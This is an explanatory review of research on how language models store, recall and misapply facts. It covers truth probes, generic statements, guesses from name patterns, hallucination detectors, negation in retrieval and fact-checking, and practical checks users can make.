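The text before a question doesn't change the facts stored in a model's weights, but it can change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how much in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one set of prompts, they told a model that it was looking at a picture and that "Four children are playing in some water" was a correct description. They then recorded a probe's score for the claim that the children were wet. They tested two Llama 2 models, plus OLMo-7b with and without instruction tuning.

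The scores generally changed with the first sentence, which is reasonable because that sentence is evidence for the claim. But they often also changed when the first sentence was unrelated to the claim or was just random characters. The kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also moved the first sentence's activations along the truth direction, and their results suggest that this affected the score of the claim that followed. This is some evidence that models use these directions when they draw inferences from a text.

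This test has no single correct response to a negated first sentence. Given a prompt in which it is "incorrect" that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a model could accept the statement and reason from it, or rely on what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues measured separately how far models departed from each policy, since no model can follow both. If the score changes after a negated sentence, the model may therefore have accepted the sentence while the stored fact stayed intact.

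The effect of context also depends on the layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and became more alike in the middle layers. Adding context generally moved the models' representations of true and false statements further apart.

A probe meant to detect truth can instead detect polarity or some other feature. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests how truthful models are. The probe scored 82% on other questions from that set but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was correct scored 63% on those eight. A probe trained on a wide range of tasks reached about 70% on new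 ones. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

Role-play is a harder test, because a model that speaks as a conspiracy theorist has to treat false claims as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, and applied eight existing probes to them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The paper, which Bürger co-wrote, describes current lie-detection probes as "far from reliable" and recommends training them on data in which truth does not correlate with other features. Bürger and colleagues had already done this for polarity by including negated statements.

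## Whether answers guessed from a typical pattern can be recognised

A model that has stored nothing about a particular Petkov can still answer confidently that "Petkov was born in Russia", because the answer fits a common pattern of surnames. To judge the answer, a user would need to know whether the model recalled it or guessed it. The same difficulty arises with generalisations such as "birds fly".

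### Rules that allow exceptions

Linguists call "Birds fly" a *generic*, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. It is still true even though penguins can't fly, whereas "All birds fly" is false. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly* that databases of common-sense knowledge contain many generics but rarely list the exceptions. A program that relies on such a database may conclude that a penguin can fly.

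Some generics are acceptable even though most members of the kind are exceptions. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only mature, fertile females do, and reject "Ducks are female", which is true of more ducks. Two ratings explain much of this. *Prevalence* is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, and *cue validity* is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than a similar one. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, give a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's judgments:

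acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

P is prevalence, from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity, from −3 to +3. The result runs from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). If people give "Mosquitoes carry malaria" a prevalence of 10 and a cue validity of 2.5, the formula gives about 1.2, so they should accept the statement. With the same prevalence and a cue validity of −1, it gives −2.5.

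Abassy and colleagues collected the same ratings from twelve models and found that the models combine prevalence and cue validity much as people do, though less clearly. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but is not characteristic of them. These models therefore do not treat a generic as just a statement of frequency.

A generic statement such as "ducks lay eggs" can be acceptable and still be a poor guide to an individual. When guessing whether a particular duck lays eggs, only how common egg-laying is among ducks matters. Most ducks don't lay eggs, so the best guess is that this one doesn't.

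### From "lions have manes" to "all lions have manes"

People who accept "Ducks lay eggs" also tend to accept "All ducks lay eggs", which psychologists call *generic overgeneralisation*. Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for it in BERT and RoBERTa with cloze questions such as "___ lions have manes". They used 5,884 statements that are true of a minority of a kind's members and 8,750 that are true of a majority. For each statement, they recorded how highly the model ranked "all", "every", "most", "many", "some" and "few".

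Ralethe and Buys's main score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of such a word, which is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On the minority statements, both models scored 0.33. On the majority statements, BERT scored 0.34 and RoBERTa 0.43. After further training on facts about animals, all four scores fell to about 0.14 or 0.15, which Ralethe and Buys interpret as less over-generalisation.

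However, "Some lions have manes" is true, and the score counts "some" as an error as well as "all". RoBERTa's first answer about lions was "Some", while BERT's was "All". A lower score also doesn't always mean a better answer. After the extra training, BERT's first answer was "Mountain", and mountain lions have no manes.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, tested whether "all", "most" or "some" best fits a generic statement in a language model. For "Tigers have stripes", they compared how probable "stripes" was after "All tigers have", "Most tigers have" and "Some tigers have". In three Mistral models, "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of naturally occurring generics, and "some" for about 18%. Some of the generics that best fit "all" are true by definition, such as "Omnivores eat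 both plants and animals", so not all of that 40% is over-generalisation. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, also documented over-generalisation in large language models.

### Stating the exception

People normally go on believing that birds fly after hearing that penguins do not. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open models do the same. They asked each model whether generics (statements like "Birds fly") were true, kept the ones it accepted, then stated an exception to each and asked again. They used about 650 common-sense generics and 260 abstract pairs, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P".

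All seven models agreed with significantly fewer generics after an exception, and four rejected all the abstract ones. The paper describes this behaviour as human-like, but it also reports that people still believe a generic after an exception.

The models also changed their answers when the added statements gave no reason to. After supporting examples, such as "Eagles have property P", Mixtral agreed with fewer than 10% of the abstract generics. After unrelated statements, such as "Hoes can be used to cut grass", four models agreed with fewer than half of the common-sense generics. Repeating the question may have signalled that the first answer was wrong. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the answers are unstable than that the models read "birds" as "all birds".

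*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested that reading directly. It gave 28 models, the newest from 2024, questions based on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. For example, one can reasonably infer from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but this isn't certain because Tweety may be a penguin. On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, scores ranged from 6% for Code Llama 34B to 97% for Claude 3 Opus, where guessing would score 50%.

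They then asked whether the conclusion "deductively" follows, once with the generic and once with "all" added. The right answer is "no" for "Birds fly" and "yes" for "All birds fly". The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for four patterns.

| Premises and conclusion | Reasonable to infer, from the generic | Deductively follows, from the generic | Deductively follows, with "all" |
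|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 80.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| The same, plus "Tweety is a sparrow" | 75.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| The same as the first, plus "Whales swim" | 73.0 | 69.9 | 65.4 |
| Adults have driving licences; Mary has none; so Mary is not an adult | 80.3 | 65.5 | 69.3 |

Adding "all" made almost no difference, although it changes the right answer. A general tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of this, but not all of it. In 87% of cases where the premises stated that Tweety does not fly, the models correctly did not infer that he does. They could therefore account for an exception stated in the prompt, but still treated a rule as certain when no exception was stated.

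Reasoning step by step often made the answers worse, although it had often helped with negation. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that some of the written reasoning treated generics as universal rules or required certainty where a reasonable inference was enough. The effect varied widely, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. The tests predate most models trained specifically to reason.

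### Guessing from names

The prompts in these tests stated the rule, but a model answering from memory may apply a rule that the prompt doesn't mention. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments, models that fail to recall a fact often fall back on over-general patterns, such as choosing a word related to the prompt. BERT similarly inferred people's native languages from their names in Poerner and colleagues' tests.

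Answers guessed from a typical pattern are often right. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a version of BERT that Google had trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They looked for facts that the model predicted correctly in a language even though no passage in that language's Wikipedia mentioned both the subject and the answer. Many of these facts were easy to guess. Some answers appeared in the question, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". Others could be guessed from a name, as in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean".

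Facts in a third group, such as *Crime & Punishment* first airing on NBC, offered no such clue. Zhao and colleagues think the model probably learned many of these from Wikipedia in another language. Their search could also have missed passages that stated the fact using a different form of the name. But for the first two groups, a correct answer is little evidence that the model had read the fact anywhere.

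Modern models can infer a lot from a name. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, gave GPT-5 about 4,000 researchers' names and asked it to choose each person's nationality from 99 countries. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Grouping the countries into 39 regions or cultures raised its accuracy to 75.3%, and using only 12 groups raised it to 79.1%, so many of its errors were confusions between related countries. For instance, "Andrey Ivanov" is a common type of name in both Russia and Ukraine. The true figures are uncertain because Ming, Shi and Hu inferred nationality from the country of each person's university.

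Ming and colleagues also checked whether a model that cannot recall a person's name substitutes one from a more common group, such as an English name for a Japanese one. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, 1,041 of which ask for a person's name. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of these correctly. The researchers used their own classifier to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong ones into 12 groups. The two sets were distributed largely similarly across the groups, but GPT-4o's accuracy differed substantially between them.

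This is some evidence against a strong overall bias towards English names, but not against guessing from patterns. A model that guesses from the context will probably answer a question about a Japanese scientist with another Japanese name, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out.

### The surname experiment

It is hard to establish what a model's training text contained about real people. Wang and colleagues avoided this by inventing 20,000 people. Each had a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and the employer's city. The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, using 50 different templates for each person, and kept the other 10,000 out of the training text.

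They linked surnames to attributes with a strength called ρ (rho), which runs from 0 to 1. With probability ρ, a person gets the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the value is random and may match the linked one by chance. If there are k possible values, the share of people with the linked value is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Suppose there are 100 cities, the surname Howell goes with Camden, and ρ is 0.9. Of 1,000 people called Howell, about 900 get Camden because of their surname and one more gets it by chance. The other 99 are exceptions, about one in each of the remaining cities. If a model has learned this pattern but has stored no facts about a particular Howell, it should give Camden a probability of 90.1%.

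Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise a model's made-up answers. They took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names to create people who did not appear in it. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and counted every answer about an invented person as false. The detectors therefore had to separate people who appeared in the training text from people who didn't.

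One detector used *perplexity*, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by its probability. Others measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible words, or examined its attention heads. The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations. The table shows what an ideal model would do in the example with 100 cities. The last column is the training penalty, −ln(p), for a person who fits the pattern and whom the model has not memorised.

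| ρ | Probability of the best guess for an unknown person | Perplexity of that guess | Penalty for a typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 1.98 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.10 |

If the model has memorised a person's birthplace, the perplexity of its answer is close to 1. A guess has a perplexity of about 100 when ρ is 0, which makes it easy to recognise, but only 1.11 when ρ is 0.9. A perfect detector could still use this small gap, though ordinary variation in the model's confidence can easily hide it.

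Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but, as expected, their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. The models also gave the value linked to the surname more often when asked about unknown people. Wang and colleagues found the same decline after adding the invented biographies to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

The failure of the probes is more surprising, because a probe can use information that does not affect the model's confidence. The last column of the table suggests one possible reason. Memorising a person removes a penalty of 4.61 when ρ is 0, but memorising a typical person removes only 0.10 when ρ is 0.9. Storing the fact then makes little difference to the penalty, so the model's activations may contain little for a probe to find. At the same ρ, the penalty for an exception is about 6.9, so training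 still strongly favours storing the fact. If this explanation is right, probes should do better on exceptions than on typical people, but the reported scores combine the two groups and so don't show whether they do.

The test was also unusually hard for the detectors, because each new person differed from a real one only in the middle name. But surnames are not the only source of such errors. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly without this link, but failed badly when the link was strong.

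### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Wang and colleagues did this with questions about people who were absent from the training text. They then measured how often the model correctly answered questions on 5,000 known people and how often it refused to answer questions on 5,000 unknown ones.

As ρ rose, the model answered more questions about unknown people and gave fewer correct answers about known ones. A closer analysis of one medium-sized model showed that almost all its failures on known people were refusals, not wrong answers. Refusal training had therefore made the model worse at distinguishing known people from unknown ones, rather than more or less cautious in general.

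Training the model to say "I don't know" about some attributes also did not make it refuse questions about the others.

Larger models did no better, but the comparison covered only models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Today's leading models are far larger and were trained on much more varied text, so they may have other ways to recognise that a person is unfamiliar.

### The test on real questions

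To look for the same effect in larger models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA. Nobody knows the value of ρ for real text, so they estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They identified the people, places and other entities in the question and in the model's most common answer over ten attempts, and calculated:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

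For example, if 80 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.08. The researchers then sorted the questions into five groups by overlap.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and consistency was measured by how often each model repeated its answer. Confidence and consistency both rose with overlap, even for wrong answers. The detectors from the surname experiment, including the probes, were also tested on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and all of them got worse as overlap rose. In the group with the highest overlap, most were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

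When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the correct American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap of "computer scientist" with the ACM was 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model followed the link between the profession and the ACM instead of using what it had read about Adve. However, Adve's name also overlapped more with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so the model could have given the same answer by relying on her name.

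Overlap is a weak substitute for ρ, because true facts also produce it. Dante and Florence appear together in many articles, and a model should be confident about the connection, so a high overlap does not show that an association is misleading. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as question difficulty or how well known the subjects are, and the researchers did not change the associations to see whether the errors changed too.

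Overlap also doesn't capture the kind of pattern the surname experiment created. Surnames ending in "-kov" can suggest Russia even if no article mentions a particular Petkov together with Russia. Even a perfect association can have a low overlap if one of the two terms is much more common. If ten articles mention a person and all of them mention Russia, but 100,000 articles mention Russia in total, the overlap is 0.0001. The SimpleQA results fit the surname experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

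### Why generalising and recognising guesses conflict

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on a learning system simpler than a language model. The system is given points that each have one of two labels. In some regions a pattern predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, while in the rest the label is random. The system's confidence ranges from 0, when it favours neither label, to 1, when it is certain. A detector treats any answer below a chosen confidence threshold as a guess.

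A system that generalises well learns the pattern, so it becomes confident about new points in the patterned regions. With enough data, its confidence there approaches 0.98, the difference between the 99% and 1% chances of the two labels, so a threshold much below 0.98 will not identify these answers as guesses. The system has little confidence about new points in the random regions, so a threshold can identify its guesses there.

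A system could avoid the problem by memorising every training example separately and favouring no answer for anything new. Every guess would then be easy to recognise, but the system would have learned nothing general. Wang and colleagues prove their result for kernel regression, under technical assumptions. Very wide neural networks can behave similarly, but the proof does not establish how actual language models behave.

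The theorem is about whether an answer was remembered or guessed, and a guessed answer can still be right. A new answer in a patterned region is a guess, but it is right 99% of the time, so high confidence in it is justified. Similarly, if the unknown people in the surname experiment had been real and ρ had been 0.9, about 90% of the guesses that followed the surname would have been correct, but the experiment counted all of them as false.

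### What confidence measures

The classifier that Ming and colleagues built has no memory of individuals, so its confidence reflects how common an answer is among people with the same name. Their data contain people called "Y. Wang" in 14 countries, with 56.5% of them in China, and the classifier predicts "China" with 55.3% confidence. This is a good estimate for the whole group, but it contains no information about any particular Y. Wang.

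A language model's confidence combines such patterns with stored facts. Suppose that 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in Russia, and a model is asked about 1,000 of them. It has stored the birthplaces of 500 and gives those answers with 99% confidence. It guesses "Russia" for the other 500 with 90% confidence. If the exceptions are spread evenly between the two groups, 450 of the guesses are right and 50 are wrong. The model's confidence is therefore accurate on average, but it is wrong about all 50 exceptions in the group it guessed.

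A threshold of 95% would remove these errors but also 450 correct answers. If the pattern held for 99% of people instead, the guesses would have the same confidence as the stored facts, and no threshold could separate them.

A model's confidence is most informative when no pattern points to an answer, as with birthdays. A model that consistently gives the same date has probably learned it, although it may have confused two people. A surname can suggest a birthplace, and one can estimate its influence by asking where invented people with that surname were born. If the model answers "Russia" with 90% confidence for invented people named Petkov, then the same confidence about a real Petkov adds nothing to what his surname suggests.

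A confident answer that goes against the pattern is better evidence of a stored fact than one that fits it. If a model gives Canada as the birthplace of one Petkov but Russia for invented Petkovs, it must be using something other than the surname. That could still be another clue, such as a first name common in Canada, rather than a stored fact.

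## What the failures mean for relying on a model's memory

The three explanations of these errors lead to different advice. If models match patterns instead of storing facts, users should look facts up elsewhere. If models store the right information but fail to use it, better questions, more reasoning or further training could help them use it. If false generalisation comes with learning from text, users can rely on a model's memory for typical cases but should look up the exceptions. Which advice is best depends on how many errors come from facts that a model never stored, and on whether looking a fact up avoids the errors with "not".

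### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. Among these facts, they distinguished those the model could also recall without the passage. They did not allow reasoning in the encoding test, because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% for the model with 1 billion weights to 23% for the one with 27 billion. In the strongest models, most of the remaining errors were failures of recall. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results, in per cent, on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

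| Wikipedia pages | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | Encoded facts recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited | 99.5 | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| Least visited | 94.5 | 63.3 | 83.4 |

The direction of the question also affected recall. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first concert but fail to name the band that played its first concert at that club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the same direction as the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder, so the models could often select a correct answer that they could not produce.

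Calderon and colleagues report that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 15% of those they had not encoded. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 11 to 12% of all the facts.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each test or question, it would be scored as having encoded 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the facts but as knowing only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of them, even though recall was no harder than encoding. But some of the gap is real, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of its encoded facts even when the questions followed the direction of the source.

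These results support the view that models hold information they fail to use, but only for ordinary affirmative questions, because the test had no negated ones. The test also left out facts that a reader could easily guess, and did not compare facts that fit a pattern with facts that break one. A model could therefore encode 98% of these facts and still store nothing about a Petkov born in Canada.

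### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B on mostly simple questions. With reasoning switched on, the models produced correct answers that they almost never reached with it switched off, even over many attempts. It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with simple questions, because a question about where Oasis first played, for example, has no steps to work through.

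Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then recalled substantially more than it did without reasoning, although the filler contained no information. Longer filler helped less and less, and never worked as well as real reasoning.

The rest of the benefit from reasoning seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, a model may list the first nine and then name the tenth. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any mention of the answer, and gave the model only the remaining facts. This recovered most of the benefit, and the facts helped even with reasoning switched off.

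But the model can invent these related facts. Answers were significantly less likely to be right if the reasoning contained even one invented fact. Difficult questions may cause both kinds of error, so this does not prove that the invented fact led to the wrong answer. Accuracy improved considerably when the researchers kept only reasoning whose facts they could verify. However, they used a search engine to verify the facts, and a user with a search engine could look up the answer directly.

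Related facts could also mislead a model about an exception. Recalling that Petkov went to school in Toronto might lead it to answer "Canada", or recalling other people called Petkov might lead it to answer "Russia". The experiments did not test such cases.

### Finding the right document

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. This can supply a fact that the model lacks, but the search itself may overlook "not".

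BM25, the standard keyword search method, scores documents by the words they share with the query. Newer systems turn the query and the documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and look for documents whose embeddings are similar to the query's. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents to support the opposite of an original claim. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it often remains elevated. They then compared how search systems scored the two versions for the same query.

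When the rewriting changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two embedding models did so in 58% and 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. The rewriting may have removed words that matched the query, so the BM25 result doesn't show that it handles negation. The embedding results matter more in practice because if a document and its opposite receive nearly the same score, the search may return either one, and the language model has to interpret the retrieved text correctly.

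van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, used pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query that fits each document. A system has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, so random ranking scores 25%. Most earlier systems did no better than this. Language models that read the query and the documents together did best, though not as well as people. Training on these pairs did not reliably help with queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

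### Using the document

A model may also fail to follow a retrieved document. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages that contradict what the model is likely to remember. The model gave the answer in the passage for only 8.5% of the questions.

Supplied text can even make the answer worse when the prompt contains a false negated statement. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, asked three models with 13 billion weights to complete prompts such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". The right response is to point out the mistake. LLaMA-2 did so for 47% of the prompts, Orca-2 for 40% and Vicuna for 22%, although LLaMA-2 completed nearly all the affirmative versions correctly. When the researchers added web search results,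 LLaMA-2 gave more false explanations. They suggest the extra text made the model more likely to answer a misleading prompt.

The models may have made these errors by going along with the user, so the word "not" may not be the main cause. Testing a false prompt without "not", such as "Saturn is the smallest planet because", would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also used the false prompt as the search query, and a neutral query about the sizes of the planets might have produced more useful text.

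### Checking negated statements

Developers often use a second model to check whether an answer agrees with its sources. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested how well models do this when the answer contains "not". They added "not" to answers, dialogue replies and summaries that earlier researchers had labelled true or false, so that the correct label changed. The negated set had 600 true and 600 false statements. All figures in the table are percentages.

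| Model | Accuracy before adding "not" | Accuracy after | False negated statements judged correctly | True negated statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 51.4 | 96.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3 | 42.0 | 77.8 | 6.2 |

Mistral seems to have rejected almost every negated statement, whether true or false. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed the accuracy of Llama-3 and Mistral on negated statements, but raised Qwen3's to 53.3%.

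Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. If someone asks which industry Richard Hawley works in, "Richard Hawley is not a chef" may be true but does not answer the question. The models were also small, and Claude Sonnet 5's perfect scores on stated rules suggest that a stronger model would do better.

Checking a negated statement is also difficult because sources rarely list what is not the case. A biography won't usually mention that its subject never won a Nobel Prize. The fact-checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore offer the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The checker may choose "refuted" only if a statement in the source contradicts the claim. Without this rule, a model tends to choose "refuted" when the source doesn't mention the claim, which makes the error rate look too high.

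A source that merely doesn't mention something does not support the claim that it is false, but a source can support a negated claim without containing the word "not". A complete list of Nobel laureates supports the claim that someone missing from it did not win, whereas a biography that doesn't mention the prize is not evidence that its subject didn't win.

### Changing the prompt or the training

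The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Varshney and colleagues told LLaMA-2 that a prompt might be misleading and showed it examples of good responses. It corrected more of the false statements but also made more mistakes on true ones. Asking the model to correct its own answers also introduced errors, as it sometimes inserted "not" into an answer that was already right.

Early attempts to train models to handle negation had mixed results. In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues reduced BERT-base's average error rate on the four parts of negated LAMA from 9% to 4% by penalising answers that the negation ruled out. The method needed an affirmative sentence beside each negated one. Without the affirmative sentences, the error rate on the T-REx questions stayed at about 21.5%. The improvement did not carry over to BERT-large. With the same learning rate but a smaller batch size, BERT-large's T-REx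 error rate rose slightly, from 23.0% to 23.5%. A higher learning rate lowered it to 20.9%, but also reduced precision on the affirmative questions from 30.8% to 28.4%.

Yoon and colleagues instead enlarge the change that "not" already makes to a model's logits, and train the model to reproduce the result:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

The multiplier β is the smallest value, no lower than 1, that lets another answer overtake the original one by a fixed fraction of the original answer's lead. A more confident answer therefore needs a larger correction.

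Suppose the logits for "Madrid" and "Paris" are 14 and 8 without "not", and 12 and 10 with it. "Madrid" still leads, but by 2 instead of 6. If the required fraction is one half, "Paris" must lead by 3, which takes a β of 2.25. The target logits are then 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 for "Madrid" and 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 for "Paris".

This raised Gemma 3-12B's answer change rate from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the benchmark used in training, with a smaller but still large gain on other benchmarks. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. However, in a separate analysis of questions that excluded the answer the model most often gave under negation, the rate rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%, so the model still repeated most of the excluded answers. The method also requires access to the weights, so users of commercial assistants can't apply it themselves.

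### Contrastive decoding

Zhang and colleagues designed a remedy for overshadowing that needs no training. Their method, CoDA, removes words from the question one at a time to find any that the model is neglecting. For a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning, it might find that removing "African" barely changes the answer. It then scores each plausible answer by how much the neglected word raises its probability:

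score = log p(answer, given the full question) − log p(answer, given the question without the word)

An answer that is equally likely with and without "African" scores zero, however popular it is. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the expected answer.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | With CoDA | Mistral-7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
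| Following a passage that contradicts memory | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowed facts about the time of an event | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowed facts made of random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains are large, but the models still failed on more than a third of the questions in every row. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and extra runs to find the neglected word.

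CoDA may not help in the worst cases, where adding "not" makes the wrong answer more likely. BERT-large gave "Plato" a log-probability of −0.24 with "not" and −1.5 without it, so CoDA would give this wrong answer a positive score of −0.24 + 1.5 = 1.26. Another word would score higher only if "not" had raised its probability by a factor of more than e^1.26 ≈ 3.5.

Another common remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and choose the most consistent answer. On the random-token facts, this lowered Llama-2's score from 20.8% to 16.4%. If a popular answer is displacing the right one, repeating the question can make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

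### Checks that users can make

Asking a model both a question and its negation can expose an error. If it answers "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked for a city that is not the capital, one of the answers must be wrong, though the repetition doesn't show which. Models repeat their confident answers most often, so discarding both would throw away many well-remembered facts. It makes more sense to reject the answer to the negated question and judge the affirmative one separately. A changed answer proves little, because a model could name Seville as the capital and Madrid as a city that is not the capital, and pass the check with both answers wrong.

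**An ordinary program can handle the negation outside the model.** Suppose a user wants to know which of Munich, Milan, Rome and Berlin are not national capitals. The user can ask the model for the capitals of Germany and Italy, and the program can then remove Berlin and Rome from the list without error. The model only has to recall affirmative facts. Asking for the name of each capital also avoids any tendency the model has to answer "yes" or "no" too often.

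Longer lists often need a separate judgement for each item, such as whether each of four chemicals is flammable. If the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that all four judgements are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That probability is 95% if the errors always occur together and 80% if they never do. For 20 independent judgements, the probability that all are right is only 36%, so a long list needs either a much more accurate model or an outside source.

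This approach works only with a complete set of candidates. To find authors who were nominated for a Nobel Prize but did not win, one could take the official list of nominees and remove the winners. Asking a model to supply the nominees from memory would bring back the original problem.

**Untypical cases are worth looking up.** Users can't rely on the model's confidence to identify them, because it can be as confident in a guess based on a common pattern as in a stored fact. Better warning signs are an obscure subject, or an answer that someone who had never heard of the subject would guess from a name or category. It is safer to search with affirmative words, such as "Petkov place of birth", since search systems can miss negation, and to read the relevant sentence in the source instead of asking a model for a verdict on it.

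### When memory is enough

A model's memory is good enough for well-known facts when the question is affirmative and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to notice. Examples are checking a capital city for a crossword and finding the name of a theory to search for. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered all four questions about a fact correctly for about 95% of the tested facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, and for about 79% of those from the least visited. The lower rate may be acceptable for suggesting leads to a researcher, but not for writing a biography.

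Requests for negative facts need more care, even if the subject is famous. Varshney and colleagues asked their three models for facts about 30 celebrities, scientists and other well-known people. Of the ordinary statements the models produced, 26 to 42% were false, compared with 59 to 72% of those that had to contain a negation. Current models may make fewer such errors, but a user who wants to know what someone has not done should still start from a complete record of what they have done.

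A model's memory alone is not enough for medical, legal or safety decisions, particularly those that depend on an exception or a "not". Van den Elsen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether they can take an epinephrine injection if they are not allergic to peanuts. A system that misses the negation in its source could tell them it is safe. It would be safer for the user to read the source or ask a pharmacist.
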